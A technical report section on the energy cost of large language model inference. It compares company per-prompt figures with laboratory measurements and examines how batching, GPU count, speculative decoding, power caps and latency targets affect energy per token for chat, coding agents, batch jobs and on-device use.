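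Token counts are an unreliable proxy for energy, though they are easy to obtain and often used as one. In the Oxford data, the configuration that generated more tokens used less energy in 18 to 24% of pairs. Two Gemma models with nearly identical token counts differed 23-fold in energy. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) reports that, of the three software-agent systems compared, the one with the fewest total tokens used the most energy.

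Hardware affects how much energy models use much more than it affects their ranking by energy use. On four systems that ran the same configurations, energy use ranged from about half to 2.2 times that of the reference system, but the order of the models was almost the same on each.

### What companies report per prompt

Laboratory tests show how energy use varies, but a commercial service has a different mix of requests and machines. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini text prompt comes from meters on machines in service in May 2025. In a June 2025 blog post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues point out that Altman gave no method and did not say which equipment the figure covers.

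Newer company figures are scarce. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) presents Google's results for 2025 but gives no new per-prompt figure. According to *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, the report itself cites a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over twelve months, the same reduction that Elsworth and colleagues published a year earlier.

Microsoft researchers calculated a similar number in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025). They divided the power of a server with eight or ten H100s by published throughput, then multiplied by the length of the answer and by PUE. They repeated this for 10,000 random combinations of length, power and PUE. For models with more than 200 billion weights and a median answer of 300 tokens, the median energy per answer was 0.31 Wh, and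 half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

The Microsoft researchers say earlier studies reported much higher figures because those studies left out batching. A widely quoted 2023 estimate was 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT query. For Llama 3.1 70B, a benchmark that runs one request at a time implies about 1 Wh per query, compared with 0.09 Wh in the Microsoft calculation.

The figures of 0.24, 0.31 and 0.34 Wh are close, which gives some reassurance about their order of magnitude. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is a median, one is an average of unknown scope and one is an estimate based on open models.

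### From accelerator energy to serving energy

Active accelerators used 0.14 Wh of Google's 0.24 Wh. The other 0.10 Wh went to processors, memory, idle machines and site overhead. Elsworth and colleagues calculate that total serving energy is 1.72 times active accelerator energy. They offer this factor in place of the factor of 2 that *MIT Technology Review* had applied to GPU-only benchmark results.

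Multiplying the laboratory figures by 1.72 makes them roughly comparable with the company figures. The Qwen 3 32B chat response then comes to about 0.05 Wh and the reasoning response to about 1.05 Wh, which is more than four times the figure for Google's median prompt. The conversion is rough because Google's sites have unusually low overhead, and another operator may keep more machines idle or use servers with more processors per accelerator.

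The server that Luo and colleagues tested also used about 1.7 times the energy of its GPUs, but the match with Google's factor is a coincidence. Their ratio covers only the server, including its fans, and leaves out idle machines and cooling for the building. Multiplying it by Google's factor would count the processors twice.

### What a median leaves out

Google's published median for the Gemini app is one model's average energy per prompt, not the energy of a single prompt. Google calculates this average for each model that serves the app, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and publishes the average of the model that serves the prompt at the halfway point. The figure would stay the same if the models ranked above that one used ten times as much energy.

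Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts, those with very high token counts or run on underused machines, uses a disproportionate share of the energy and would skew an average. The median is reasonable for telling users how much energy a typical prompt uses, but an operator planning a grid connection needs the total, which depends on the average.

In the Microsoft calculation, a billion queries a day at the median of 0.31 Wh would use 0.31 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Oviedo and colleagues put the total at 0.7 GWh, an average draw of about 29 megawatts (MW), because long answers raise the average above the median and because the calculation adds 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. If one query in ten is a long one, with a median of 5,000 output tokens and 3.91 Wh, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, or about 71 MW, even though the median across all queries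 hardly changes.

Even 3.91 Wh may be too low for long answers. Oviedo and colleagues had throughput data only for answers of up to 4,000 tokens and assumed throughput stays constant beyond that length, whereas Yang and Armour measured a steep fall. The calculation also leaves out the energy that agents use for tools and for managing long contexts.

### Long agent tasks

An agent may call the model dozens of times for one instruction, and each call may carry the whole conversation so far. Luo and colleagues gave a coding agent 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and ran them one at a time. A task took about 830 Wh (2,989 kJ) at the server, roughly as much as 3,500 median Gemini prompts.

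The agent used 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times the 0.92 joules the same server used under a heavy load of chat requests. Most of the difference comes from the agent running alone. Mathematics problems run one at a time, without tools, took 29.8 joules per token, 32 times the chat figure. The agent's longer contexts and its pauses account for the remaining factor of about two. While it ran commands and tests, the GPUs were nearly idle but still drew about 150 watts, and the CPUs stayed busy.

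A commercial service would run many agents together and avoid much of that loss. The measurements imply about 51,000 output tokens per task. At 0.92 joules per token, a task would still take 13 Wh, or as much as about 55 median Gemini prompts. This estimate does not account for the longer contexts.

Rereading context could add a great deal to the energy an answer takes. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covering 752 tasks and nearly a billion tokens. Cached context that the model read again made up 94.8% of the tokens, while new output made up only 0.4%. The model read about 260 cached tokens for each token it wrote, and the cached context per call grew 5.3-fold over a typical long session.

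Cached tokens skip prefill, but the model still reads their cache entries for every new token. In the worked example of the Token-Energy Law, a history of 150,000 tokens instead of 6,000 would raise the cache term from 0.065 to about 1.6 joules, roughly five times the original total for a token. Such a history is far longer than any that Niu and colleagues tested.

How much energy this adds in practice is uncertain, because outsiders can't measure the power use of Anthropic's machines. Vartziotis and colleagues applied two formulas to the same log. EcoLogits, a public estimator that computes GPU energy from output tokens alone, gave an average of 2.58 Wh per call. Their own formula, which also counts the energy used to read the cache, gave 64.7 Wh. Averaged over the 752 tasks, these come to about 13 and 330 Wh per task, respectively.

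The higher estimate is weakly supported. Reading the cache makes up about 90% of it, but the researchers had checked the underlying model only on requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. They place their figures at or towards the high end of the plausible range. The lower estimate errs in the other direction, because it gives the same GPU energy for an answer whether the model refers back to a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

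Both estimates put the energy of an agent's call well above that of a chat prompt. Vartziotis and colleagues used 0.24 to 0.31 Wh for a chatbot prompt, which suggests that the 2025 figures were still the standard reference in November 2026. The median agent call took three to four times as much energy as a prompt by EcoLogits and 60 to 77 times as much by their own formula. Willison's January 2026 post gives one heavy Claude Code user's estimate that a day's work uses as much energy as about 4,400 typical queries, or roughly one run of a dishwasher.

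Users have some control over this energy use. If the engineer had started every task in a new session, without the context of earlier ones, the higher estimate would be about 61% lower. The real reduction would be smaller, because an agent in a new session may have to find some of the same information again.

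## What a faster response costs in energy

Most of the laboratory figures in the previous section come from servers running full batches with no deadline. Answering faster usually takes more energy per token. For a given model and machine, each speed per user has a minimum achievable energy per token, and these minimums form a frontier. An operator on the frontier can gain speed only by using more energy per token, though one whose server is badly set up may be able to improve both speed and energy use.

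### What a larger batch saves

A GPU draws static power for as long as it is on, plus dynamic power that rises with the amount of calculation and data movement. Chung and colleagues give the example of a job that keeps 60% of a GPU's arithmetic units busy. The chip still draws its full static power, so about 40% of it is wasted. A larger batch cuts the energy per token by a factor of three to five because it occupies more of the chip and shares each reading of the weights among more users. The saving levels off when the chip is fully occupied. On one B200, a coding model with 30 billion weights approached that point at about 512 requests.

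Larger batches cut energy per token by a larger factor when the starting point is a single request. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured 11 models on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*. In the nine models with results for both batch sizes, going from a batch of 1 to a batch of 64 reduced GPU energy per token by a factor of 24 to 41 for dense models and 7.5 to 13 for mixture-of-experts models.

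How much batching slows responses also depends on the model's design. Increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 lengthened the gap between tokens by 9 to 34% on the dense models, but by 2.5 to 4 times on the mixture-of-experts models. Each request added to a mixture-of-experts model may need different weights from the others in the batch, so batching saves less energy on these models and slows responses more.

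### Adding GPUs

An operator can also speed up answers by splitting a model across more GPUs, so that each reads fewer weights per token. But the GPUs spend time exchanging results and each has less work to do, so doubling the number of GPUs less than doubles the speed. When Chung and colleagues added B200s without changing the batch size, energy per token rose in every comparison, and the time between tokens fell in 81% of them. With H100s, the time between tokens always fell, and energy per token rose in 93% of comparisons.

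Extra GPUs can save energy when a lack of memory keeps the batch small. One H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory, could run OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B with at most 64 requests at a time. Two H100s could handle 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. A B200 has 180 gigabytes and could already handle 3,072 requests, so a second one added only overhead.

A larger Qwen model with 235 billion weights shows both effects. At the same batch size, two B200 GPUs used less energy per token than four. But two ran out of memory at a batch size that four could still handle, and with larger batches the four reached about 0.4 joules per token, the lowest of any set-up tested. Four GPUs also used the least energy per token at every speed.

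Some set-ups waste both time and energy. With one very large coding model in an 8-bit format, the serving software had to assign whole requests to individual GPUs instead of splitting each request across them. GPUs with short requests then waited for those with long ones, drawing static power while idle. The 8-bit version was slower and used more energy than the 16-bit version at every batch size. In such cases, it makes sense to remove the delay before trading speed against energy.

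### Two chip generations at the same speed

A fair comparison between chips has to hold speed constant, because running a chip slowly can make it look efficient. Chung and colleagues limited the median gap between tokens to 50, 100 or 250 milliseconds (ms) and found each language model's lowest-energy configuration on the H100 and the newer B200. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons. The median saving was 35% and the largest was 82%.

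B200s usually used less energy than the older H100s, but there were notable exceptions at tight latency limits. At 50 ms, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights used less energy on two H100s with a batch of 128 than on one B200 with a batch of 64. A model with 235 billion weights used 33% less energy on eight H100s than on two B200s. Spreading the work over more H100s made each step fast enough to fit a larger batch within the limit, and the larger batch saved more energy than the older chips added.

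The size of the biggest reversal is unclear because the paper reports in one place that the B200 used up to 53% more energy than the two H100s, and in another that the H100s used 53% less than the B200. The second figure would mean that the B200 used more than twice as much.

A gap of 50 ms between tokens means 20 tokens per second, which is slower than the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI takes as the minimum for acceptable service. Many commercial services therefore run faster than any speed in this comparison. The B200 can reach higher speeds than the H100, so it may regain its advantage at those speeds, but the 35% saving doesn't show that it does.

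### A worked example for one rack

Epoch AI's model of inference can trace the whole frontier for one machine. As in the first section, the example is Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The rack processes the next users' prompts while it writes the current answers, so the time for a batch depends on whichever takes longer, doing the arithmetic or reading memory.

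With ideal hardware, a batch of B users needs 1.5 × B ms of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B ms of reading. Epoch AI then adjusted the model to match 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. In the best fit, the chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and each decode step takes another 5 ms for communication and other delays. A 1,000-token answer has 1,000 steps, so its time in milliseconds is

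max(1.5 × B / 0.65, (869 + 0.5 × B) / 0.30) + 5,000

For 870 users, the arithmetic takes 2,008 ms and the reading takes 4,347 ms. Adding 5,000 ms to the longer time gives 9,347 ms. Each user therefore receives 107 tokens per second, and the rack produces about 93,000 in total.

Calculating energy per token also requires the rack's power draw. SemiAnalysis gives an all-in figure of 1.87 kilowatts (kW) per GB200, or about 135 kW for 72 chips. Epoch AI gives no energy figures, so the last column is this report's own estimate, which combines the two sources and leaves out speculative decoding.

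| Users in the batch | Time for the answer | Speed per user | Throughput | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 s | 124 tokens/s | 12,400 tokens/s | 10.9 J |
| 870 | 9.3 s | 107 tokens/s | 93,000 tokens/s | 1.45 J |
| 5,000 | 16.5 s | 60 tokens/s | 302,000 tokens/s | 0.45 J |
| 10,000 | 28.1 s | 36 tokens/s | 356,000 tokens/s | 0.38 J |

Energy per token rises steeply at the highest speeds. Going from 36 to 60 tokens per second makes answers 70% faster and raises the energy per token by 18%. Going from 60 to 107 makes them 77% faster but more than triples the energy per token. Going from 107 to 124 makes them only 16% faster and takes 7.5 times as much energy per token. In this model, even a single user would get only about 127 tokens per second, because the fixed 5 ms and the time to read the weights add up to nearly 8 ms per step, however few people share the rack.

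The number of people a site can serve at once falls faster still. One megawatt (MW) supplies about 7.4 such racks, which can serve 74,000 simultaneous users at 36 tokens per second each, 37,000 at 60, and about 6,500 at 107. Faster answers finish sooner and make room for other users, so the number of answers per hour falls less, by a factor of 3.8 from the slowest setting to the fastest.

The adjustments also change the best batch size. With ideal hardware, throughput stops rising at about 870 users. At 30% of rated bandwidth, reading remains the slower task until the batch reaches about 4,500 users. Beyond that, throughput still rises slowly because more users share the fixed delay.

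Several inputs are uncertain. The estimate assumes that the rack draws 135 kW at every batch size, but Chung and colleagues found that GPUs draw less power with small batches. If the rack drew only 70% of 135 kW with 870 users, the energy per token would be about 1.0 joule instead of 1.45. Epoch AI also gives the arithmetic time for decode as 0.3 ms per user in one place and 0.5 ms in another. The lower value would raise throughput at the largest batch by about 12%.

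### Tokens per megawatt in benchmarks

InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, provides a check on these estimates. It runs the same model on different systems at many settings and plots throughput against speed per user. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), which introduces the company's own chip, includes InferenceX results for Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia's GB300, the successor to the GB200. The GB300 processed 11,862 tokens per second per kilowatt at its most efficient setting and 120 tokens per second per kilowatt at its fastest, which gave each user 182 tokens per second.

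Those totals appear to count prompt and output tokens together. With eight prompt tokens for every output token, they correspond to about 0.76 joules per output token at the efficient end and 75 joules at the fast end. OpenAI used the chips' rated power and left out the rest of the server. On the same basis, with 1.2 kW for each GB200, the worked example gives 0.24 joules per output token for its largest batch. The benchmark's 0.76 joules is about three times as high, even though the benchmark used the newer GB300.

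The worked example is therefore probably too optimistic at the slow end. Epoch AI says that the highest-throughput benchmark runs of these models used systems much smaller than a full rack, so a batch of 10,000 is outside the range of its data. The example is too pessimistic about top speed, since the GB300 exceeded the model's ceiling of 127 tokens per second without speculative decoding. In both the benchmark and the estimate, energy per token rises slowly at first and then very steeply as responses get faster.

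Other InferenceX results follow the same pattern. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the throughput of each GPU about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

Each curve also ends at a maximum speed. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared three generations of Nvidia racks using speculative decoding to run DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. The GB200 rack reached at most 250 tokens per second per user, and the GB300 at most 300. At those speeds, latency is the limit, because more power would let the operator run more racks but would not make any of them faster.

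Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin, reached 350 tokens per second per user. It produced 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt at 300 tokens per second per user (10.4 joules per token) and 70,703 at 350 (14.1 joules per token), so the 17% increase in speed raised the energy per token by 36%. The GB300 rack produced about 18,000 tokens per second per megawatt at 300, or roughly 56 joules per token. Below 100 tokens per second per user, Vera Rubin produced only about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. The Vera Rubin results come from the cloud company CoreWeave, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

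The most efficient type of machine can depend on the target speed. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) report in *InferenceX v2* that at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a 72-chip GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary eight-chip server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage had nearly disappeared. The rack's advantage comes from fast links between many chips, but the small batches used at higher speeds need few enough chips to fit in one ordinary server.

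GPUs generate tokens for a single user far more slowly than their memory bandwidth would allow. An eight-GPU B200 server can in theory fetch 64 terabytes per second, and the model GLM-5 in a 4-bit format needs about 21 gigabytes per token, which would allow about 3,000 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to the thousands of small programs that the GPU must run one after another for each token, each of which takes time to start and finish. This delay hardly matters with large batches, but at high speeds it takes up much of the time, and the chip draws static power while it waits.

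Serving software called TileRT replaces these small programs with a single one that runs throughout decode. On eight B200s it reached 340 tokens per second for one user, compared with a previous best of 181 on a GB300 rack. It served only one request at a time, and each GPU processed 160 tokens per second, including prompt tokens. A GB300 set-up with 12 users processed about 240 per GPU and gave each user 154 tokens per second. Compared with that set-up, TileRT more than doubled the speed per user and lowered throughput per GPU by a third. This is a much better trade-off than the older software offers at the high-speed end of the curve. SemiAnalysis did not report TileRT's energy use.

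SemiAnalysis bases its per-megawatt figures on the power a site must set aside, which is the same at every speed. At high speeds, chips run small batches and draw less than the power set aside for them, so the figures overstate the rise in actual energy use.

### Speculative decoding

Batching shares each reading of the weights among several users, while speculative decoding shares it among several tokens of the same answer. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the proposed tokens that come before the first one that fails the check, then adds one of its own. If it keeps three, the user receives four tokens from a single reading of the large model's weights.

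Speculative decoding, in which a model checks several drafted tokens at once, can save energy as well as time because moving data uses much more energy than calculating with it. On a chip closely related to the H100, fetching one byte from memory takes about 93 picojoules, while one 16-bit operation takes about 0.5 picojoules. When the server has a single request, the arithmetic units are mostly idle and can check extra tokens with little extra time or energy. With a large batch, the units are already busy, and every rejected token wastes computation.

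Ma and colleagues tested five drafting schemes on their 11 models, using short coding prompts and 512-token answers. For a single request, the best scheme for each model cut GPU energy by a median of 54% and the time between tokens by a factor of 1.3 to 4.3. At a batch size of 64, the best scheme still saved 15 to 52% of GPU energy on the models that could run it.

The saving shrank with batch size on most models but grew on two mixture-of-experts models. It rose from 32% for one request to 51% for 64 on Qwen3-Coder, and from 15% to 33% on JoyAI-LLM-Flash. When such a model serves one request, checking several proposed tokens may require reading weights that a single token would not need. A large batch already uses most of the weights, so checking extra tokens probably adds less reading.

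The largest dense model, gemma-4-31B-it, shows how batching and speculation combine:

| Requests and method | Energy per token | Gap between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request, no speculation | 12.65 J | 33.2 ms |
| 1 request, speculation | 2.91 J | 7.8 ms |
| 64 requests, no speculation | 0.52 J | 56.6 ms |
| 64 requests, speculation | 0.25 J | 28.9 ms |

Without speculation, this model missed a target of 25 ms per token even at a batch size of one, so neither savings elsewhere nor extra power could have met the target on that chip. With speculation, it met the target even with 32 requests in the batch, at 19.0 ms per token. The other ten models could meet the target without speculation, but speculation cut the minimum energy per token they needed to meet it by 18 to 69%. Speculation lets a server keep a larger batch within the same target, so it can shift the frontier between speed and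 energy and improve both.

Speculative decoding can waste energy when many requests are processed together. Drafters that propose many tokens work well for a single request but poorly for large batches, because the large model must check every proposed token, including those it rejects. For a model with 4 billion weights running on an H100, checking 16 tokens at a time stopped saving energy between batch sizes of 16 and 32, and used extra energy beyond that. On an H200, the loss began at a batch size of 16. The H200 fetches data almost twice as fast but calculates at about the same rate, so its arithmetic units become the limit at smaller batch sizes. A setting tuned on one chip may therefore waste energy on another.

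The energy saved also depends on the text, because code is more predictable than conversation. At a batch of 64, the best saving was lower on conversation than on code, by a median of 11 percentage points. The drafter for Qwen3-Coder had about 5.9 tokens accepted per check on code and two to three on conversation. At the same batch size, it saved 51% of the energy on code but used more energy on conversation than running without a drafter. A chat service would therefore be wrong to plan its power around savings measured on code.

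Testing conditions can also inflate the results. Commercial servers record and replay sequences of GPU instructions to avoid delays. When Ma and colleagues switched this feature off, the apparent saving for a single request rose by 19 to 39 percentage points on the mixture-of-experts models, because speculation removed delays that a real server would not have. They left the feature on for their own figures, which still cover only GPU boards, short prompts and batches of up to 64. With long contexts, each user's cache keeps memory the bottleneck, so the benefit may last to larger batches.

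Ma and colleagues recommend that an operator short of power first raise the batch size, then check whether adding a draft model for speculative decoding saves any more energy. A single request with speculative decoding uses about as much energy per token as a batch of 2 to 8 requests without it. An operator whose latency target rules out larger batches has more to gain from speculative decoding.

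### Power caps and clock speeds

The operator can also slow the chip itself. A processor needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, so its power rises faster than its output. Running very slowly also wastes energy, because the chip draws static power for longer. An intermediate speed uses the least energy for each piece of work. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) call this speed the Joule Point in *The Joule Point*.

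They describe a GPU's power with the formula

P = P₀ + a × r^β

where r is the rate of work as a fraction of its maximum, P₀ is the fixed power, a sets the scale of the part that varies, and β measures how steeply that part rises. Energy per piece of work is proportional to power divided by rate:

P/r = P₀/r + a × r^(β − 1)

The first term falls as the chip speeds up, and the second rises when β is greater than 1. Their sum is U-shaped. Setting its slope to zero gives a × r^β = P₀/(β − 1), and so the power at the minimum is

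P₀ × β/(β − 1)

On Nvidia's A100, the fixed power is about 120 watts and a typical value of β is about 5. With these values, the formula gives a minimum at 150 watts, or 38% of the card's 400-watt rating. Apartsin and Aperstein measured the minimum at about 46%, so the formula explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts where the minimum falls.

Capping the A100 at 46% of its maximum power cut the energy per inference by 29% and made each job take 1.24 times as long. An operator therefore needs 1.24 times as many cards to keep the same total output. The cap suits a site that has spare chips but is short of power, and it lowers output at a site that is short of chips. With one image-recognition model, a megawatt of capped A100s did about 50% more work than a megawatt of uncapped ones, but using the full megawatt took about 5,500 cards.

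These savings include only the GPU board's energy, but the rest of the server also draws power while a slower job runs. Adding 100 to 200 watts per GPU for this equipment moved the best cap to about 57% of rated power and reduced the saving to 12 to 18%.

The evidence for language models is thin, because only one of the 20 models tested was a language model in its decode phase. Most were image-recognition networks, and the tests used the A100 and two smaller cards, not the H100 or B200. Decode is usually limited by memory, so lowering the clock speed should reduce its output less than that of a job limited by arithmetic, but the energy saving may not be the same size.

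Ma and colleagues found a smaller benefit on a newer chip, the H200, when they held its clock at 1,500 megahertz while running a model with 8 billion weights. Without speculation, energy per token fell by 4 to 11% and throughput by 3 to 7%. With speculation and at least 16 requests, the lower clock saved no energy, because the arithmetic units were busier and the chip's normal power limit had already slowed it to nearly that speed. The savings from speculation and from lower clocks are therefore not simply additive.

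A power cap can also be so low that reducing it further slows the response and increases energy use. The 300-watt cap that Luo and colleagues tested on single mathematics problems is in this range.

When jobs have different deadlines, setting the same power cap on every chip is a poor way to keep a group of chips within a power limit. Apartsin and Aperstein used their measurements to calculate what would happen to 18 A100s, each running a different model, if the group could draw only 60% of its rated power. With the same cap on every chip, 6 of the 18 jobs would stay within 10% of their full-speed latency. With a separate cap for each chip, 16 would, because some models run at almost full speed under a low cap, which leaves more power for the others.

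## Which limit comes first in five kinds of use

Which limit comes first depends on how quickly the model must answer. A person reading a chat needs a few tokens per second, a robot may need a decision within a tenth of a second, and the results from a large batch of documents may not be needed until the next morning.

### Phones, laptops and robots

A battery limits the total energy a device can use between charges, and heat limits the power it can draw for more than a minute or two.

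Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception*, tested nine models that accept images, running them on Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots. On Thor, the newer board, Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion weights, used 943 joules to give a 256-token answer about a picture. About 119 joules went to processing the picture and about 824 to writing the answer. A 50 watt-hour battery, roughly the size of a laptop's, holds 180,000 joules, enough for at most about 190 such answers if it powers nothing else.

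Speed was less of a problem than energy. A model with 3 billion weights wrote 66 tokens per second, more than ten times as fast as people read. The team's formula gives a power draw of about 88 watts for the 12B model, which implies about 27 tokens per second. At that power, the battery would last 34 minutes. A larger battery would allow more answers, but a looser latency target would add little because the model already writes faster than people read.

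Phones have smaller batteries. The capacities and voltages in *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) work out to 12.7 Wh for the iPhone 14 and 17.8 Wh for the Pixel 8. In 2024, Meta's *MobileLLM* paper estimated that a model with 7 billion weights would drain an iPhone in under two hours of conversation. More recent tests use smaller models and newer phones.

In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues had an iPhone 16 Pro write 20 long answers in a row with a 1.5-billion-weight model. The run used 5% of the battery, so a full charge would cover about 400 answers of 819 tokens each. Few people ask that many questions in a day, so neither the battery nor the speed limits occasional use. But the 20 answers took about 11 minutes, so an assistant that ran all the time would empty the battery in less than four hours.

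Laptops drain even faster. Tummalapalli and colleagues estimate that a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 GPU lasts two to three hours in continuous use, but in their own measurements, twenty answers used 12% of the charge in about five and a half minutes. At that rate, the battery would last less than an hour.

Heat limits a phone long before the battery runs out. The iPhone reached 40 tokens per second at first, slowed sharply by the third answer and settled at 24. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at about 10, with its screen off and its software set to limit heat. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *EnerInfer* that the outer shell of a phone running at its highest clock speeds could pass 42 °C within 100 seconds. They treat that temperature as the limit of comfort.

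Even the hot iPhone generated text about five times as fast as people read, which leaves room to slow it down to save energy. In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, reducing speed by 20% produced 40% more tokens per joule. That figure counts only the energy used by the phone's AI processor and memory. Across the whole device, including the screen, their method saved at most 11% of the energy.

Constant use also wears the battery out. Guégain and Coignion cite ratings of 500 to 1,000 full charges before a phone battery falls to 80% of its original capacity. At one charge every four hours, a phone would reach 1,000 charges in less than six months.

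With larger models, latency can become the limit before energy does. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, ran eight models on the processor of a Galaxy S25 Ultra and asked each for a summary of up to 100 tokens. The smallest used about 50 joules and the largest more than 300. At 300 joules each, a battery like the Pixel 8's could power about 210 summaries, but models with 8 or 9 billion weights took well over ten seconds per summary. Ehsani and colleagues consider this too slow for conversation, where pauses of more than two or three seconds are disruptive. Their standard is a little strict, since a user can start reading before the summary is finished, but the 8-billion-weight model was also slow to produce its first token.

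A very low-power chip can have the same effect. Tummalapalli and colleagues also tested a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, with a Hailo-10H AI chip. It drew less than 2 watts and would run for about a day on 50 Wh, but it generated only 6.9 tokens per second because its memory was slow. A 500-token reply took 72 seconds, and a larger battery would not reduce that time.

### Chat from a data centre

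The usual benchmark for chat is reading speed. In *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng estimates that a person reads roughly 6 tokens per second, assuming 250 words a minute and about three quarters of a word per token. Zou and colleagues cite averages of 4.8 tokens per second for reading and 3.3 for listening. *Andes* (2024), a study of text streaming, argues that delivering text faster than the user takes it in does not improve the experience.

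Average reading speed is too low a target because some people read faster and tokens arrive unevenly. *TokenFlow* (2025) cites evidence that readers notice interruptions below about 12 tokens per second and lose interest when an answer takes more than 1.3 seconds to start. Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens per second is well above the 12-token threshold.

Giving up that margin by relaxing the latency target would add very little capacity. In the worked example for one rack in the previous section, a token takes 0.38 joules at 36 tokens per second. The same formula gives 0.32 joules at 6 tokens per second, a saving of about 15%. The rack could not achieve even that saving, because the batch would have to grow to about 70,000 users, whose caches would take up nearly 20 terabytes, more than the rack's accelerators can hold. To serve many more people, the site needs more chips or more power, whichever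 it lacks.

The wait for the first token is harder to control. *Andes* shows that long queues build up during traffic surges on a server that leaves much of its memory unused at other times. Spare machines shorten these queues, so an operator with enough chips and power to run them can meet this target too.

Reading speed is a less useful benchmark for reasoning models because users don't read most of the output. Chung and colleagues measured reasoning responses of about 7,000 tokens. At 36 tokens per second, a response of that length takes more than three minutes, and the user sees little until the end. For such answers, latency can be the limit while the site still has spare power.

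### Coding agents

A coding agent reads far more input than a chat model does. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. At the median, the server could take up to 99.2% of the input from its cache. This avoids prefill for those tokens, but the server must still read the cache during decode.

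In Epoch AI's example, a history of 140,000 tokens takes up 4.9 gigabytes, at 35 kilobytes per token. On the same rack at 36 tokens per second, the formula gives about 700 agent sessions instead of 10,000 chats, and the energy per token rises from 0.38 to about 5.3 joules. This rough estimate leaves out the extra arithmetic that long contexts need, so the real gap may be wider.

Allowing slower responses saves only a limited amount of energy, because reading each session's own cache takes about 3.8 joules per token at any batch size. Even removing the latency target would save less than 30%. On smaller servers, the caches may fill the memory before the batch is large enough to achieve that saving. For agents that work unattended, memory therefore limits the output of each machine, and the site's supply of chips or power limits the number of machines.

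Nobody needs to read each token, but someone may be waiting for the result. The tasks that Luo and colleagues measured took about 51,000 output tokens each. Generating them takes 24 minutes at 36 tokens per second and 8 minutes at 107, not counting time for tests and other tools. Ng wrote in his letter that slow generation becomes a bottleneck because an agent may generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before it shows the user anything.

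Splitting the work among several agents shortens the wait only if they can work at the same time. In *Characterizing Performance-Energy Trade-offs of Large Language Models in Multi-Request Workflows*, Ifath and Haque (2026) use "critical path" for the longest chain of dependent model calls, which sets the minimum time for the whole task. A reviewing agent, for example, can't start until the coding agent has produced something to review.

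Such dependencies also reduce the benefit of batching. On an Nvidia A100, Ifath and Haque found that choosing the right batch size cut energy per token by a factor of up to 2.6 for a search assistant, whose requests share a long prompt. Batching helped only partly for a team of coding agents, and it was counterproductive for summaries that each build on the one before. Each test batched requests from only one kind of workflow, but a large service could fill the gaps with other customers' requests.

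### Overnight batch jobs

For a job due by morning, the speed of each answer hardly matters. Suppose a company wants 1,000-token summaries of a million documents of 8,000 tokens each. The rack in the worked example, running at its largest batch size, would finish in about 47 minutes and use about 105 kilowatt-hours. It could do ten such jobs in an eight-hour night. A customer with more work than that needs more racks and the power to run them. A later deadline would help with a single oversized job, but not with the same amount of work every night.

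These jobs also suit power caps. Ifath and Haque found that capping a GPU's power gave modest but predictable energy savings and reduced throughput, and they recommend it for work such as offline summarisation. An operator can also run batch jobs when power is plentiful.

OpenAI charges less for work that can wait. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a standard price of $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for batch work and $100 for Fast mode. The same output therefore costs four times as much in Fast mode as in a batch.

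A long chain of dependent steps is the exception. An agent that has to write a million tokens one after another needs 7.7 hours at 36 tokens per second, which just fits into an eight-hour night. A longer chain would finish by morning only if generation were faster. Extra racks would not help, because they could not run the later steps until the earlier ones were done.

### Live voice and machine control

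Some answers are useless if they come late. A robot that needs a new decision ten times a second has 100 milliseconds (ms) for each one.

None of the models Duan and colleagues tested on the Thor board could process a camera image that quickly with the main software they used. Before writing any tokens, the fastest model needed more than 200 ms and Gemma 3 4B needed 1.54 seconds. Other software cut one model's image-processing energy from 25.5 to 8.1 joules, which suggests a time of about 130 ms, still too slow. The board drew no more than about 66 watts during this step in a mode that allows 120, so it was not short of power. A larger battery would have let the robot run longer but would not have made it react sooner.

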